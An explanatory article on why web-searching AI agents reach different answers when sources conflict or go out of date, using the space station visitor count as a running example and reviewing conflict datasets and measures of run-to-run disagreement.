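# Why web-searching AI agents give different answers when sources conflict or go out of date

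## How a web-searching agent reaches an answer, and where two runs part

A web-searching agent is a language model that can call tools over several steps before it answers a question. Its two main tools are a search tool, which returns a ranked list of results, and a tool that opens pages from that list. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer this kind of search, and longer-running versions, often sold as "deep research", may search many times before they write a report. Searching lets the model find information published after its training text ends.

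But an agent searching for a number often finds several candidate values, which are figures that different sources give as the answer to the same question. Some are current, some are old, and some measure a slightly different thing. Two agents may then settle on different figures, and so may one agent that gets the same question twice. A run is one complete attempt, from the first step to the final answer. Someone comparing two conflicting runs needs to work out why the answers differed and which test would show the reason.

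### A count that keeps moving

While building CONFLICTS, a dataset for studying search results that disagree, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025, *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*) searched Google with a version of the question "How many people have visited the International Space Station?" The results gave four values: 244 as of September 2021, 258 as of May 2022, "over 260" with no date, and 279 as of March 2024. These could all have been correct when published, because the total rises as new crews bring first-time visitors, while old pages stay online.

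The total has since changed again. The latest exact count from NASA, the US space agency, appears to be 292 individuals from 26 countries, on an undated image page. An older NASA image page, still online in July 2026, gives 279 from 22 countries, and another gives 280. The station overview on NASA's website had "over 280" in December 2025, while its *Partner Astronauts* page still had "over 260" in June 2026. An agent that trusts only NASA therefore has five figures to choose from.

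News reports add a sixth. WZID's *The International Space Station marks 25 years of nonstop human presence*, a radio station's copy of a November 2025 Associated Press story, puts NASA's count at 290. According to Amateur Radio Newsline's *Crew-11 Arrives, Begins Work Aboard ISS*, a crew with two first-time space travellers had reached the station on 2 August, which probably raised the count from 290 to 292. If so, the news story's figure was three months out of date when it appeared, and 292 dates from the summer of 2025.

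More people have arrived since then. *NASA Astronaut Anil Menon, Crewmates Arrive at Space Station* (Taveau, 2026) reported one crew's arrival on 14 July 2026, and *Record breaker! SpaceX Crew-13 astronauts dock at ISS less than 8 hours* (Wall, 2026) reported another's on 1 October. The tracking site *Who's Aboard the ISS Right Now* lists two members of the October crew, Luke Delaney and Sergey Teteryatnikov, as having first flown that month. So the true total is probably at least 294, and an agent that answers "292" today is most likely wrong, even though 292 is the best official figure.

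### The loop

An agent with this question starts by writing a search query, perhaps "number of people who have visited the ISS". The search tool returns a ranked list of pages, and the model may open one, several or none of them. It takes notes on what it has read, then either writes another query or stops and gives one answer.

Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, write this loop down as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. Four lines describe each step:

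$$a_t \sim \pi_{\text{query}}(\cdot \mid q, b_t)$$

$$i_t \sim \beta_{\text{env}}(\cdot \mid a_t)$$

$$h_t \sim \pi_{\text{sum}}(\cdot \mid q, b_t, i_t)$$

$$b_{t+1} \sim \pi_{\text{update}}(\cdot \mid q, b_t, h_t, a_t)$$

Here *q* is the question and *t* counts the steps. The state *b* is a string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each finding that might bear on the question. A digit is one if the evidence so far supports that finding, and every digit starts at zero. The action *a* is either a new query or the decision to stop. If the agent searches, *i* is what the search engine returns, *h* is the model's notes on it, and the last line turns the notes into a new state. "258 people as of May 2022" and "279 people as of March 2024" would have separate digits, and if a run never finds the March 2024 figure, the second digit stays at zero.

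The symbol ~ in each of the four lines means a random draw from a probability distribution. The model makes three of these draws. The draw in the second line comes from the outside world, because pages change and a search service may return different results for the same query.

### Snippets and pages

For each page it finds, a search tool usually returns only a title, a web address, a short extract called a snippet, and sometimes a publication date. An agent can answer from snippets alone, without opening the pages, which saves time and works for many questions.

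Relying on snippets works badly when sources conflict, because the words that would explain the conflict are often outside the snippet. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", Cattan and colleagues got snippets that gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years, and looked contradictory. In the full articles, the years referred to different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of a first car. Because snippets often left out crucial context, the researchers fetched the full pages and extracted the passages closest to each query, each a few hundred words long.

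Dates are easy to lose in the same way. The oldest of the space station figures comes from a source according to which, as of 12 September 2021, 244 people had made 403 spaceflights to the station. Without the date, that sentence reads like a current fact. If the excerpt is cut differently, 403 can also look like a possible answer.

### Why the same input gives different runs

A language model writes its text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For each position it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

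$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Then it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. The temperature setting, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token.

Suppose a model is partway through writing a search query and has only two possible next words, "total" with a score of 2 and "latest" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "total" has a probability of 73 percent and "latest" 27 percent, so two independent runs choose different words about 39 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are 88 and 12 percent, and the runs differ about 21 percent of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "total" approaches 100 percent. Even then, hosted models do not always return identical text, because small numerical differences between calls can change which word scores higher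 when the scores are close.

Changing one word in a query affects the rest of the run only if the search returns different results. The agent then continues from different evidence, and every later step can differ too. Zhai and colleagues distinguish the randomness a step adds from the randomness carried over from earlier steps. Even when a step involves no chance, the agent will still act differently in two runs that reach that step in different states.

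They also tested how randomness in different parts of the agent affects its answers, setting the temperature of one part to 0.5 at a single step and keeping the other parts deterministic. When the randomness was in the state update, two runs ended in different answers 59 percent of the time if it came at the first step and 32 percent if it came at the third. For note-taking, the figures were 58 and 28 percent. Timing hardly mattered for query-writing, at 37 and 36 percent. These were hard research questions, which the agent answered correctly only 34 to 52 percent of the time in the same tests, and two runs would probably disagree less often on a simple count. In these experiments, what the agent made of its early results did more to make runs diverge than what it searched for.

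Prior knowledge, meaning what the model can answer from its training without searching, affects the answer indirectly, through the draws. It is not part of the state *b*, which starts at zero and records only evidence that the agent has gathered. A model whose training text ends in mid-2022 might answer 258 without searching. If it does search, that number can affect how it words its query and make one result seem more plausible than another. The agent may also stop searching early if the first snippet matches that number. Such a match is weak confirmation, since the snippet and the training text may both come from the same old page.

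Two runs of the same agent start with the same prior knowledge, so that knowledge cannot by itself make them diverge, though it can make one outcome more likely in both. Two agents that use different models don't share the same prior knowledge, so they may lean towards different numbers before either has searched. Cattan and colleagues treat conflicts between a document and the model's stored knowledge as a separate problem from conflicts between documents, and their dataset covers only conflicts between documents.

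### Three constructed runs

The three runs below on the space station question are invented, as is the order of the search results, but the four values are those Google returned for CONFLICTS. Suppose someone asks the question in April 2024, when 279 is the best available answer.

In the snippet run, the model searches for "how many people have visited the ISS". The top snippet gives 244 people and 403 spaceflights, with the date cut off. The model notes "244 people", stops searching without opening any pages, and answers 244.

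In the old-page run, the model writes the same query, but the search tool puts the page with 258 first. The model opens it and reads that 258 people from 20 countries had visited as of May 2022. In its notes, it records the number and that a page supports it, but not the date. It answers 258. The model did more work than in the snippet run and can cite a page it opened, but its answer is still almost two years out of date.

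In the date-comparing run, the model adds "latest total 2024" to its query, and the page with 279 comes up first. The model opens that page and the other three, and writes down all four values with whatever dates it can find. The total counts everyone who has ever visited the station, so it can't fall, and the dated figures rise over time from 244 to 258 to 279. The undated "over 260" is consistent with 279. The model answers 279, as of March 2024.

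| Point in the run | Snippet run | Old-page run | Date-comparing run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | plain question | same words | adds "latest total 2024" |
| Ranking | 244 on top | 258 on top | 279 on top |
| Page opened | none | the May 2022 page | all four |
| Notes | one number, no date | one number, no date | four values, three dates |
| Final choice | 244 | 258 | 279, as of March 2024 |

The snippet run and the old-page run first differed in how their search results were ranked, before the model had made any different choices. Even with identical rankings, they might soon have diverged, because only one of them opened a page. The date-comparing run differed from both, starting with its query.

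The last row does not show how well each run performed the last step. When the old-page run had to choose, its notes held one number with no date, so a model that compares dates would have had nothing to compare. Given those notes, the model in the date-comparing run would probably have answered 258 as well. The snippet run could also have been right by luck. If it had received the ranking with 279 on top, it would have answered 279 without opening a page, and a grader who saw only the answer would have had no reason to think it less careful than the run that checked everything.

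Two runs can also diverge at the last step, when the model writes its answer, even if everything before it was the same. Cattan and colleagues print two real answers to the space station question, both from models that were given search results instead of searching themselves. One answer gives 258 as of May 2022 and adds that other sources have over 260, but leaves out 279, which was among the results. The other gives 279 as of March 2024 and lists 258 and 244 as older figures. The researchers had fixed the query, the ranking and the choice of pages, so none of these can explain the difference. They do not say which model or instructions produced each answer, and two answers are too few to tell whether the cause was a different model, a different prompt or just random sampling.

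## Sorting out why sources give different values

Two runs may give different numbers even if both used accurate pages, so anyone judging the answers needs to know why the sources differ before deciding which run, if either, went wrong.

Strictly speaking, sources conflict only when their answers to the question cannot all be right as stated. Five questions, asked in order about each pair of candidate values, help to establish this:

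1. Do both values measure the same thing?
2. Do they use the same definition and unit?
3. Do they hold for the same date?
4. Do they differ by more than rounding?
5. If they still disagree, is the matter in dispute, or is one source wrong?

A "no" to any of the first four questions explains at least part of the difference but may not explain all of it, so it is worth going through the whole list. Error comes last because a page can look wrong when it addresses a different question.

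### The checks on hard cases

Sources may give different values because they measure different things. One query in CONFLICTS, the dataset behind the space station example, is "Who has the biggest airport?" By land area the answer is King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia, at nearly 300 square miles. By passengers it is Hartsfield-Jackson in Atlanta. The units show the difference here, but they don't help with when Toyota "first came", since every candidate answer is a year. Stating what happened in each year does help. In 1933 a loom maker opened the car division that became Toyota, and in 1937 that division became a separate company. The question could also refer to when Toyota entered a particular country.

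Sources can give different values for the same quantity because they define it differently or use different units. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared data from 55 websites on 1,000 stocks in July 2011. On the day examined closely, the sites gave an average of 1.14 different values for a stock's previous closing price, but 6.89 for its price-to-earnings ratio. A closing price leaves little room for interpretation, whereas the ratio depends on which period's earnings a site uses.

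Across both collections, 70 percent of the data items had more than one value. Li and colleagues attributed nearly half of these disagreements to ambiguity, 20 percent to out-of-date data and 30 percent to mistakes. The items were database entries from 2011, so these shares may not apply to ordinary web pages.

Sources can give different values because the values have different as-of dates, the dates for which they hold. A value's as-of date can be much earlier than the date on its page. For the number of countries with same-sex marriage, Google returned pages that gave 35, 37 and 38. The page with 35 started from 32 countries in 2022 and added Andorra, Estonia and Greece. Dates probably explain only part of the disagreement, though Cattan and colleagues treat all of it as a matter of outdated information. Liechtenstein and Thailand began to allow same-sex marriages in January 2025, which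 would raise the count from 35 to 37. The remaining difference probably comes from Taiwan, which has allowed them since 2019 but is counted as a country on only some lists. If so, 37 and 38 are equally current, and an agent that always prefers the newest page could give either.

**Same precision.** One page says that the Titanic set sail on Wednesday 10 April 1912 and another says April 1912. These agree, and only the level of detail differs. For numbers, Li and colleagues allowed a difference of 1 percent of the median of all values given for an attribute *A*:

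$$\tau(A) = 0.01 \times \text{median}(\bar{V}(A))$$

The tolerance for times was ten minutes. A fixed tolerance can hide a real change. It would treat space station visitor totals of 290 and 292 as equal, although two new visitors had probably arrived between the two counts. The date check should therefore come before the rounding check.

**Dispute or error.** One page says season 5 of the television series *Prison Break* came out on 4 April 2017, and another says 30 May 2017. The season began on the April date and ended on the May date, so the second page gives the end date as the release date. Tracing a number back to its origin often shows how an error arose, but it does not settle a dispute such as whether fasting benefits people with diabetes. Small studies found weight loss and a lower need for insulin, while other sources advise against fasting, and pages on both sides may accurately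 report the evidence they rely on.

Counting how many pages agree is a weak way to tell which value is correct. In the stock and flight data, more than half of the sources gave the correct value in only about 70 percent of cases. In over 10 percent, a wrong value had at least as many sources as the correct one. Some sites also shared data, often of low quality, so five pages with the same number may all rely on one source.

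Checking values in pairs also helps, because some answers to a question can conflict while others are compatible. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) gives three answers to a question about future sea-level rise: several metres in 50, 100 or 200 years, 59 centimetres this century, and 30 to 130 centimetres by 2100. The paper's annotators marked the first answer as conflicting with each of the others, but they did not mark the other two as conflicting, since 59 lies within the range. A stricter date check might remove some of the marked conflict, because a rise of several metres over 200 years is compatible with 59 centimetres by 2100.

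### When the question is the problem

An underspecified question leaves out a date, place, unit or definition that the answer depends on, so sources can give different values without contradicting each other. Asking again with the missing detail distinguishes this from a source conflict. Specifying land area in a question about the largest airport rules out Atlanta and removes the disagreement. But sources still give two dates for "When did season 5 of *Prison Break* premiere?", so at least one page must be wrong.

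The question "How many countries have same-sex marriage?" is in the present tense, which implies today's date, so 35 is an outdated answer rather than another valid reading. A page that gives this answer is stale, meaning that it was once correct but no longer is. The question is also ambiguous because it doesn't define what counts as a country.

Many test questions have such gaps. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to look for them in several widely used question sets, and it flagged between 16 percent and more than half of the questions. Models did significantly worse on the flagged questions. When the researchers rewrote those questions to fill the gaps and kept the reference answers (the answers that a benchmark counts as correct), models consistently did better. The researchers describe this improvement as an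 upper bound on what clearer wording can achieve.

*Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) classifies the missing details in two sets of questions about pictures, E-VQA and InfoSeek. It found that 59 percent of E-VQA questions and 47 percent of InfoSeek questions were ambiguous. In E-VQA, 27.5 percent of questions lacked a place or the level of geographical detail, 21.5 percent lacked an attribute, and 10 percent lacked a time. For example, "How big can this plant become?" could be about height or diameter. The paper attributes the ambiguity mainly to automatic question writing, which drops such details. Questions written by people may have fewer gaps.

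Leaving a detail out of a question can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports a test in which five models received the same factual questions in a full and an underspecified version. In the 469 cases where a model answered both, it was right on only the full version 97 times and right on only the underspecified version 20 times. Some of the 97 answers marked wrong may be right under a different reading of the question, which is a risk when an underspecified question is graded against a single reference answer.

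### The CONFLICTS categories

Cattan and colleagues built CONFLICTS to test whether models can recognise why sources differ and answer accordingly. It has 458 queries, with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Two annotators with linguistic expertise separately assigned every query to one of five categories and then discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the result. The annotators could also choose "other", but never did. Models are expected to answer differently for each category.

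| Category | Queries | How the sources relate | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | same answer, apart from wording or detail | states it directly, without alternatives |
| Complementary information | 115 | different answers that can all be right | combines them, without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | opposing views or findings | summarises the disagreement neutrally |
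| Outdated information | 62 | some pages predate a change | prefers the newest information and may mention older figures |
| Misinformation | 5 | at least one page is likely wrong | ignores the wrong page |

The categories roughly follow the five checks. Sources that measure different things or define them differently fall under "complementary information", and sources that differ in precision fall under "no conflict". To separate complementary answers from conflicting opinions, the annotators asked whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers.

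Cattan and colleagues describe 297 of the queries, or 65 percent, as conflicting, but that total includes 115 with complementary answers. In the other 182, or 40 percent of all queries, the answers can't all be right.

Neither percentage measures how often ordinary searches run into conflict, because the researchers took their queries from earlier datasets, most of which tended to produce disagreement. Of these queries, 162 came from a set of contested yes-or-no questions, 146 from sets of questions whose answers depend on place or time, and 95 from a set about fast-changing facts. Only 55 came from a set of supposedly unambiguous questions. The small number of misinformation cases may be partly due to the search engine ranking unreliable pages lower.

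### Can models name the category?

When given the query, the search results and the five category definitions, the models in the original study chose the right category between 53.1 percent (Qwen 2.5 72B) and 65.3 percent (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the time. Always answering "no conflict" would have been right 35 percent of the time.

Newer models do somewhat better. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, set aside 52 of the queries for development and tested on the other 406, where Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0 percent. When they reran Gemini 2.5 Flash on all 458 queries, it scored 60.7 percent, almost five points below the published figure, possibly because the hosted model had changed or because the original paper did not state some settings.

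The same study found that giving a model a list of checks can make it less accurate. Khatri and colleagues tested 11 "decision models", which return probabilities for fixed options and write no text. They compared one direct question about the category with five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answers differ and whether all of them could be correct. The yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy for all 11 models, by 10 to 24 points. One model classified 89 of 102 contested queries as complementary information because it often judged opposing opinions to be compatible. Asking about opinions earlier recovered much of the loss, but did not significantly outperform the direct question for any model. The models answered all five questions in one pass, so the result is weak evidence about how well the checks would work for a person going through them one by one.

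Single false pages were hard to spot. The researchers took 96 queries whose results did not conflict and rewrote one result in each set to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52 percent of the altered sets as misinformation, compared with 3 percent of the originals. It also changed its label for 3.4 percent of queries when rerun on the same input, and for 9.4 percent when the researchers shuffled the results.

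### What knowing the category changes

Cattan and colleagues then had models answer the queries under four prompting conditions. The scores below are the percentage of answers that showed the expected behaviour, across five models, one of them in two modes. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched human judgement on 89 of 100 sample answers.

| Condition | What the model gets besides the query and results | Average | Range |
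|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | nothing | 64.5 | 59.4–68.3 |
| Pipeline | the category it predicted in an earlier step | 73.5 | 67.5–76.6 |
| Taxonomy-aware | all five definitions, to name the category and answer in one step | 71.2 | 68.3–76.2 |
| Oracle | the annotators' category | 88.7 | 87.6–90.6 |

Giving the model the true category raised the average by 24 points. Using a category the model had predicted itself raised it by 9 points, and the one-step version raised it by almost 7, though the paper's text gives that last gain as 5.5.

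The answers improved mostly in how they handled disagreement and only a little in finding the right value. For the 228 queries with a single correct answer, the models already included that answer about 87 to 92 percent of the time under the vanilla prompt, and giving them the true category barely changed this. These percentages count answers that list an outdated value alongside the correct one.

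The gains also varied by category. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its thinking mode, the true category raised its score on conflicting opinions from 36 to 88 percent, which accounts for about three-fifths of the model's overall gain. On outdated information and misinformation together, its score rose only from 74 to 80 percent. Someone whose two runs disagree about a count can therefore expect much less than a 24-point gain from telling the model the type of conflict.

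The size of the effect also depends on the grader. Khatri and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their main grader was more lenient and passed 87.9 percent of vanilla answers, 91.6 percent of answers with predicted categories and 95.3 percent of answers with true ones. With a second grader, true categories still helped, but predicted ones did not.

Cattan and colleagues also read 40 failed answers. On queries with complementary answers, the most common mistake was giving only one. When only one answer was right, the models often hedged or listed several. A general instruction to mention more alternatives would help with the first problem but worsen the second.

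### How common is conflict?

Other collections report rates from 25 to 57 percent, but they don't measure the same thing.

To build the QACC dataset, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, searched Google for 1,510 questions that an earlier dataset had labelled unambiguous and showed annotators up to ten snippets for each. A question counted as conflicting if two snippets, each read on its own, suggested different answers. About 25 percent of the questions were conflicting (19 to 29 percent, depending on the part of the dataset), and these had an average of 2.47 different answers. Almost 40 percent of questions beginning with "how" were conflicting, compared with about 20 percent of those beginning with "who".

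Models did worse on the conflicting questions. GPT-4o mini matched the reference answer exactly on 42.5 percent of them, compared with 54.1 percent of the rest. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong, because the annotators who chose them most often picked the answer supported by the most snippets and seldom relied on dates.

Even these "unambiguous" questions can depend on a definition. For the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album, the answers in the snippets included 2 July 2011 and 17 June 2003. The earlier date is probably for a mixtape, which may or may not count as an album.

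ConfRAG has a much higher rate of contradictions. In *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,814 questions and about 9.6 web pages for each. They found contradictions among the pages for 1,037 questions (57.2 percent). They had first used a language model to select questions likely to be controversial or misunderstood, such as whether to avoid dairy products during a cold.

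ConfRAG tests models on three tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. The model must group pages that give the same answer (answer clustering), state every distinct answer (answer coverage), and give the reasons behind the answers (reason coverage). GPT-4.1 scored 0.47, 0.45 and 0.16, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.46, 0.36 and 0.11. People scored 0.69, 0.51 and 0.28 on a sample of 150 questions. The researchers told the models how many different answers to look for, which is help that a searching agent doesn't get. However, the scoring relied on set keywords and could miss a correct paraphrase, which may partly explain why even people covered only about half of the answers. About a quarter of GPT-4.1's groupings scored zero because they broke the grouping rules, for example by putting one page in two groups.

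The rate of conflict in NatConfQA reflects only how Nachshoni and colleagues built the dataset. They started from fact-checking collections on climate and health and wrote 269 items with conflicting answers and 408 without. They contributed a label for each pair of answers, which shows exactly where the conflict lies. Without special instructions, eight models pointed out 38 to 68 percent of the conflicting pairs. Asking them to look for conflicts raised this by 7.5 to 27.6 percentage points, but slightly lowered the quality of answers to questions without conflicts.

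| Collection | Questions | Share in conflict | Source of the questions | What counts as conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONFLICTS | 458 | 65%, or 40% without complementary answers | mostly datasets prone to disagreement | any category except "no conflict" |
| ConfRAG | 1,814 | 57% | a filter for controversy | claims that exclude each other |
| QACC | 1,510 | 25% | a set labelled unambiguous | different answers from different snippets |
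| NatConfQA | 677 | 40% | fact-checked claims | two answers that cannot both be true |

The choice of questions probably explains most of the spread. QACC has the lowest rate despite having the loosest definition of conflict, because nobody selected its questions for controversy. Its 25 percent is the most useful of these figures for plain factual questions, though it could be too high or too low. Snippets can make compatible pages look contradictory, as with Toyota, but they can also omit a different value further down the page. QACC also used only one annotator per question, and an expert check of 50 questions found only moderate to good agreement about which ones were in conflict.

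### One right value or several

A question has one right value if it specifies what to measure, which definition to use and, at least implicitly, the date, and if the facts are not in dispute. An agent should then give that value with its as-of date, and need not treat an old page as a competing view.

An underspecified question can have several right values, one for each reading. For the airport question, Cattan and colleagues accept an answer that names both King Fahd and Atlanta and says what each leads in. They reject one that names only King Fahd, although every statement in it is true. The researchers preferred a combined answer to asking the user which reading they meant because they wanted one approach that worked for all their categories.

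When studies disagree, the right answer describes the disagreement, but models often don't do this. Nachshoni and colleagues examined 80 faulty answers to questions with conflicting sources. In 42 percent of them, the model picked one answer. In 13 percent it made up information to reconcile the conflicting answers, and in 17 percent it merged them into something more general, for example by averaging the numbers. If one source attributes 0.45°C of warming to greenhouse gases and another 0.8°C, neither supports the average of 0.625°C.

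The same distinctions apply when two runs disagree. If one answers "King Fahd" and the other "Atlanta", both are incomplete, and rewording the question should remove the disagreement. If the answers are 35 and 38 countries, one is out of date. If they are 37 and 38, it helps to ask each agent for its list of countries and compare the two.

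## Measuring how often runs disagree

To measure how often runs disagree, a tester can ask the agent the same question many times under the same settings, group the answers that mean the same thing, and count the pairs of runs whose answers fall in different groups. Two conflicting answers are not enough to show how often this happens, because a third run might repeat either answer or give a new one.

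### Merging equivalent answers

Comparing the raw text doesn't work, because agents rarely word a reply the same way twice. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave office-assistant agents each task ten times. Fewer than 5 percent of the final messages matched exactly, even when the agents had used the same tools in the same order.

The tester therefore has to reduce each reply to a bare answer. Zhai and colleagues used a language model to extract the answer from each report, then grouped equivalent answers before counting them. The tester also has to convert numbers to a common unit, so that 2 kilometres and 2,000 metres count as one answer, and decide how much rounding to allow.

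The choice of rule for matching answers can matter more than the agent's behaviour. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) graded the same answers by a strict rule and a loose one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 43.6 percent of the time when its answer had to match the reference answer exactly, and 81.5 percent when one only had to contain the other. Even the loose rule rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". It would be far too loose for numbers, since "29" would match "292", and a reply listing both 258 and 279 would match either.

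Suppose an agent gets the space station question ten times in April 2024. It answers 279 five times, 258 three times and 244 twice. Two of the five correct replies read "279 people" instead of "279". The table shows what four merging rules do to these ten replies.

| Merging rule | Group sizes | Pairs that differ, of 45 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| identical text | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 37 | 0.82 |
| same number | 5, 3, 2 | 31 | 0.69 |
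| within 6 percent | 5, 5 | 25 | 0.56 |
| within 8 percent, linked in a chain | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last rule fails because 258 is within 8 percent of both 244 and 279, but 244 and 279 are 12.5 percent apart. If the tester merges each value with its neighbour in turn, all ten replies end up in one group and the measured disagreement falls to zero. Allowing no tolerance is safest for a count of people.

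Some replies don't fit an existing group. "Over 260", for example, is compatible with 279 but is a different answer, so it should have its own group. It is better to count refusals and timeouts separately, since two runs that both time out have not agreed on an answer. The tester should also write down the grouping rule before looking at the results, because it is easy to pick a tolerance afterwards that makes an agent look consistent.

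### The disagreement rate

The disagreement rate is the probability that two independent runs on one question end in different answers, after merging. If *n* runs produce several values, and *n<sub>v</sub>* of them give the value *v*, the estimate is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\sum_v n_v(n_v - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Ten runs make 45 pairs. If the runs split 5, 3 and 2 among three answers, then 5 × 3 + 5 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 31 pairs differ, so the disagreement rate is 31/45, or 0.69. A common shortcut is to subtract the squared shares from one, which gives 1 − 0.25 − 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.62. That is too low because it also pairs each run with itself.

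Zhai and colleagues get the same number from a measure they call normalised total variance. They write each answer as a list of zeros with a single one, whose position shows which answer the run gave. Total variance is half the average squared distance between the lists of two independent runs:

$$\text{TV}(Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Y_1 - Y_2 \rVert^2$$

The squared distance between two runs' lists is 0 if the runs agree and 2 if they differ, because the lists then differ in two places. Half the squared distance is therefore 0 or 1, and its average is the share of pairs that differ. Normalising divides each list by its length as a vector, which is already 1 when a run gives a single answer.

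The variance version also works for things a run can have several of, such as cited pages. Two runs that each cite four pages and have two in common get a score of 0.5. Scoring citations helps show whether runs with different answers read different pages or drew different conclusions from the same ones. In a test with ten runs on each of 20 hard research questions, the researchers' unmodified agent had disagreement scores of 0.62 for answers, 0.62 for citations and 0.83 for the individual facts in its reports.

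The same method can compare two agents if each pair contains one run from each. If a second agent answers 279 nine times and 258 once, it disagrees with the first agent in 52 percent of pairs. But the first agent's own runs disagree with each other in 69 percent of pairs, so a single conflict between the two agents is weak evidence of a lasting difference between them.

Mehta uses a simpler measure, the agreement score, which is the share of runs that give the most common answer. It is 0.5 in the ten-run example. The score doesn't depend on how the other answers are spread, so it is also 0.5 for a 5–5 split and for ten runs in which five agree and the other five all give different answers. The disagreement rates for those two cases are 0.56 and 0.78.

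### Measures based on right and wrong

Many studies record only whether each run was right. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, then measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between questions:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here σ<sub>b</sub>² is the variance between the questions' average scores, and σ<sub>w</sub>² is the variance between runs on the same question. An agent with 50 percent accuracy has a correlation of 1 if it always gets the same half of the questions right, and 0 if it has an even chance of getting each question right.

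Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, applied this measure to GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that can require web search and other tools. The researchers work at You.com, which provides a search service for AI developers. In October 2025, they ran each of 165 questions 64 times, using GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search. OpenAI has since released several newer models.

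| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Pairs of runs with different scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |

The last column is calculated from the published variances, because the probability that two runs on one question get different scores is twice σ<sub>w</sub>². On Level 3, the hardest level, two GPT-5 runs on the same question got different scores about twice as often as two GPT-4o runs. This complicates the researchers' view that GPT-5 is much more consistent as well as more accurate, which they base on the rise in correlation from 0.304 for GPT-4o to 0.629 for GPT-5. GPT-4o failed almost every question at this level, so its scores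 differed little between questions and its correlation stayed low. GPT-5 could solve some of the questions and not others, which raised its correlation even though its runs varied more.

On FRAMES, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 with search had the highest accuracy of eight set-ups (77.3 percent) and the lowest correlation (0.496). That comparison used only 50 questions. In both tests, runs that took longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong, so slow services may have caused some of the variation.

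Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran the same 165 GAIA tasks five times each with 15 models, the latest from the spring of 2026. They measured what they call outcome consistency:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

*N* is the number of tasks and *p̂<sub>t</sub>* is the share of runs that succeeded on task *t*. A task contributes 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest were not reliably more consistent than older ones. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Some models were more consistent on the hardest tasks, probably because they failed those tasks on every run.

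Agents may be slightly less consistent than these scores suggest. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which removes most of the deliberate randomness. Using only five runs per task also inflates the scores a little. A task with a 50% chance of success should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

Neither measure can replace the disagreement rate, because both treat all wrong answers as the same. In the ten-run example, outcome consistency is 0 if 279 is correct. If none of the three values is correct, it is 1, the maximum, even though the agent gave three different answers.

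### Runs that agree on a wrong answer

A low disagreement rate is encouraging but doesn't show that the answer is right. Mehta tested this with 8,000 runs, in which four models each answered 200 questions ten times. The questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The agents searched a fixed set of ten paragraphs per question, eight of them irrelevant, so changes to the web couldn't affect the results.

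When three runs agreed, their shared answer was still wrong 12 to 13 percent of the time for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and 27 percent of the time for Gemini 3 Pro. The first three models gave unanimous wrong answers to about 7 percent of all questions, and Gemini did so for 17 percent. Requiring five runs to agree lowered the error rate only slightly, to about 10 percent for GPT-5 and 26 percent for Gemini, and GPT-5's five runs agreed on fewer than half of the questions.

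Mehta also reports that between 5.5 and 10 percent of tasks were "consistent-wrong". "Consistent" here means that the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, whether or not they ended in the same answer. Consistent tasks made up 61 percent of Claude's errors and 25 percent of Llama's.

Some of these errors are grading mistakes. On the hardest questions, one annotator checked the consistent tasks that had been marked wrong and judged that about 30 percent of the answers were correct but worded differently from the reference answer, while the rest were real errors. Mehta attributes the real errors to an early wrong step, such as searching for the wrong person, that later steps don't correct. If most runs take the same wrong step, a vote among them won't correct it either.

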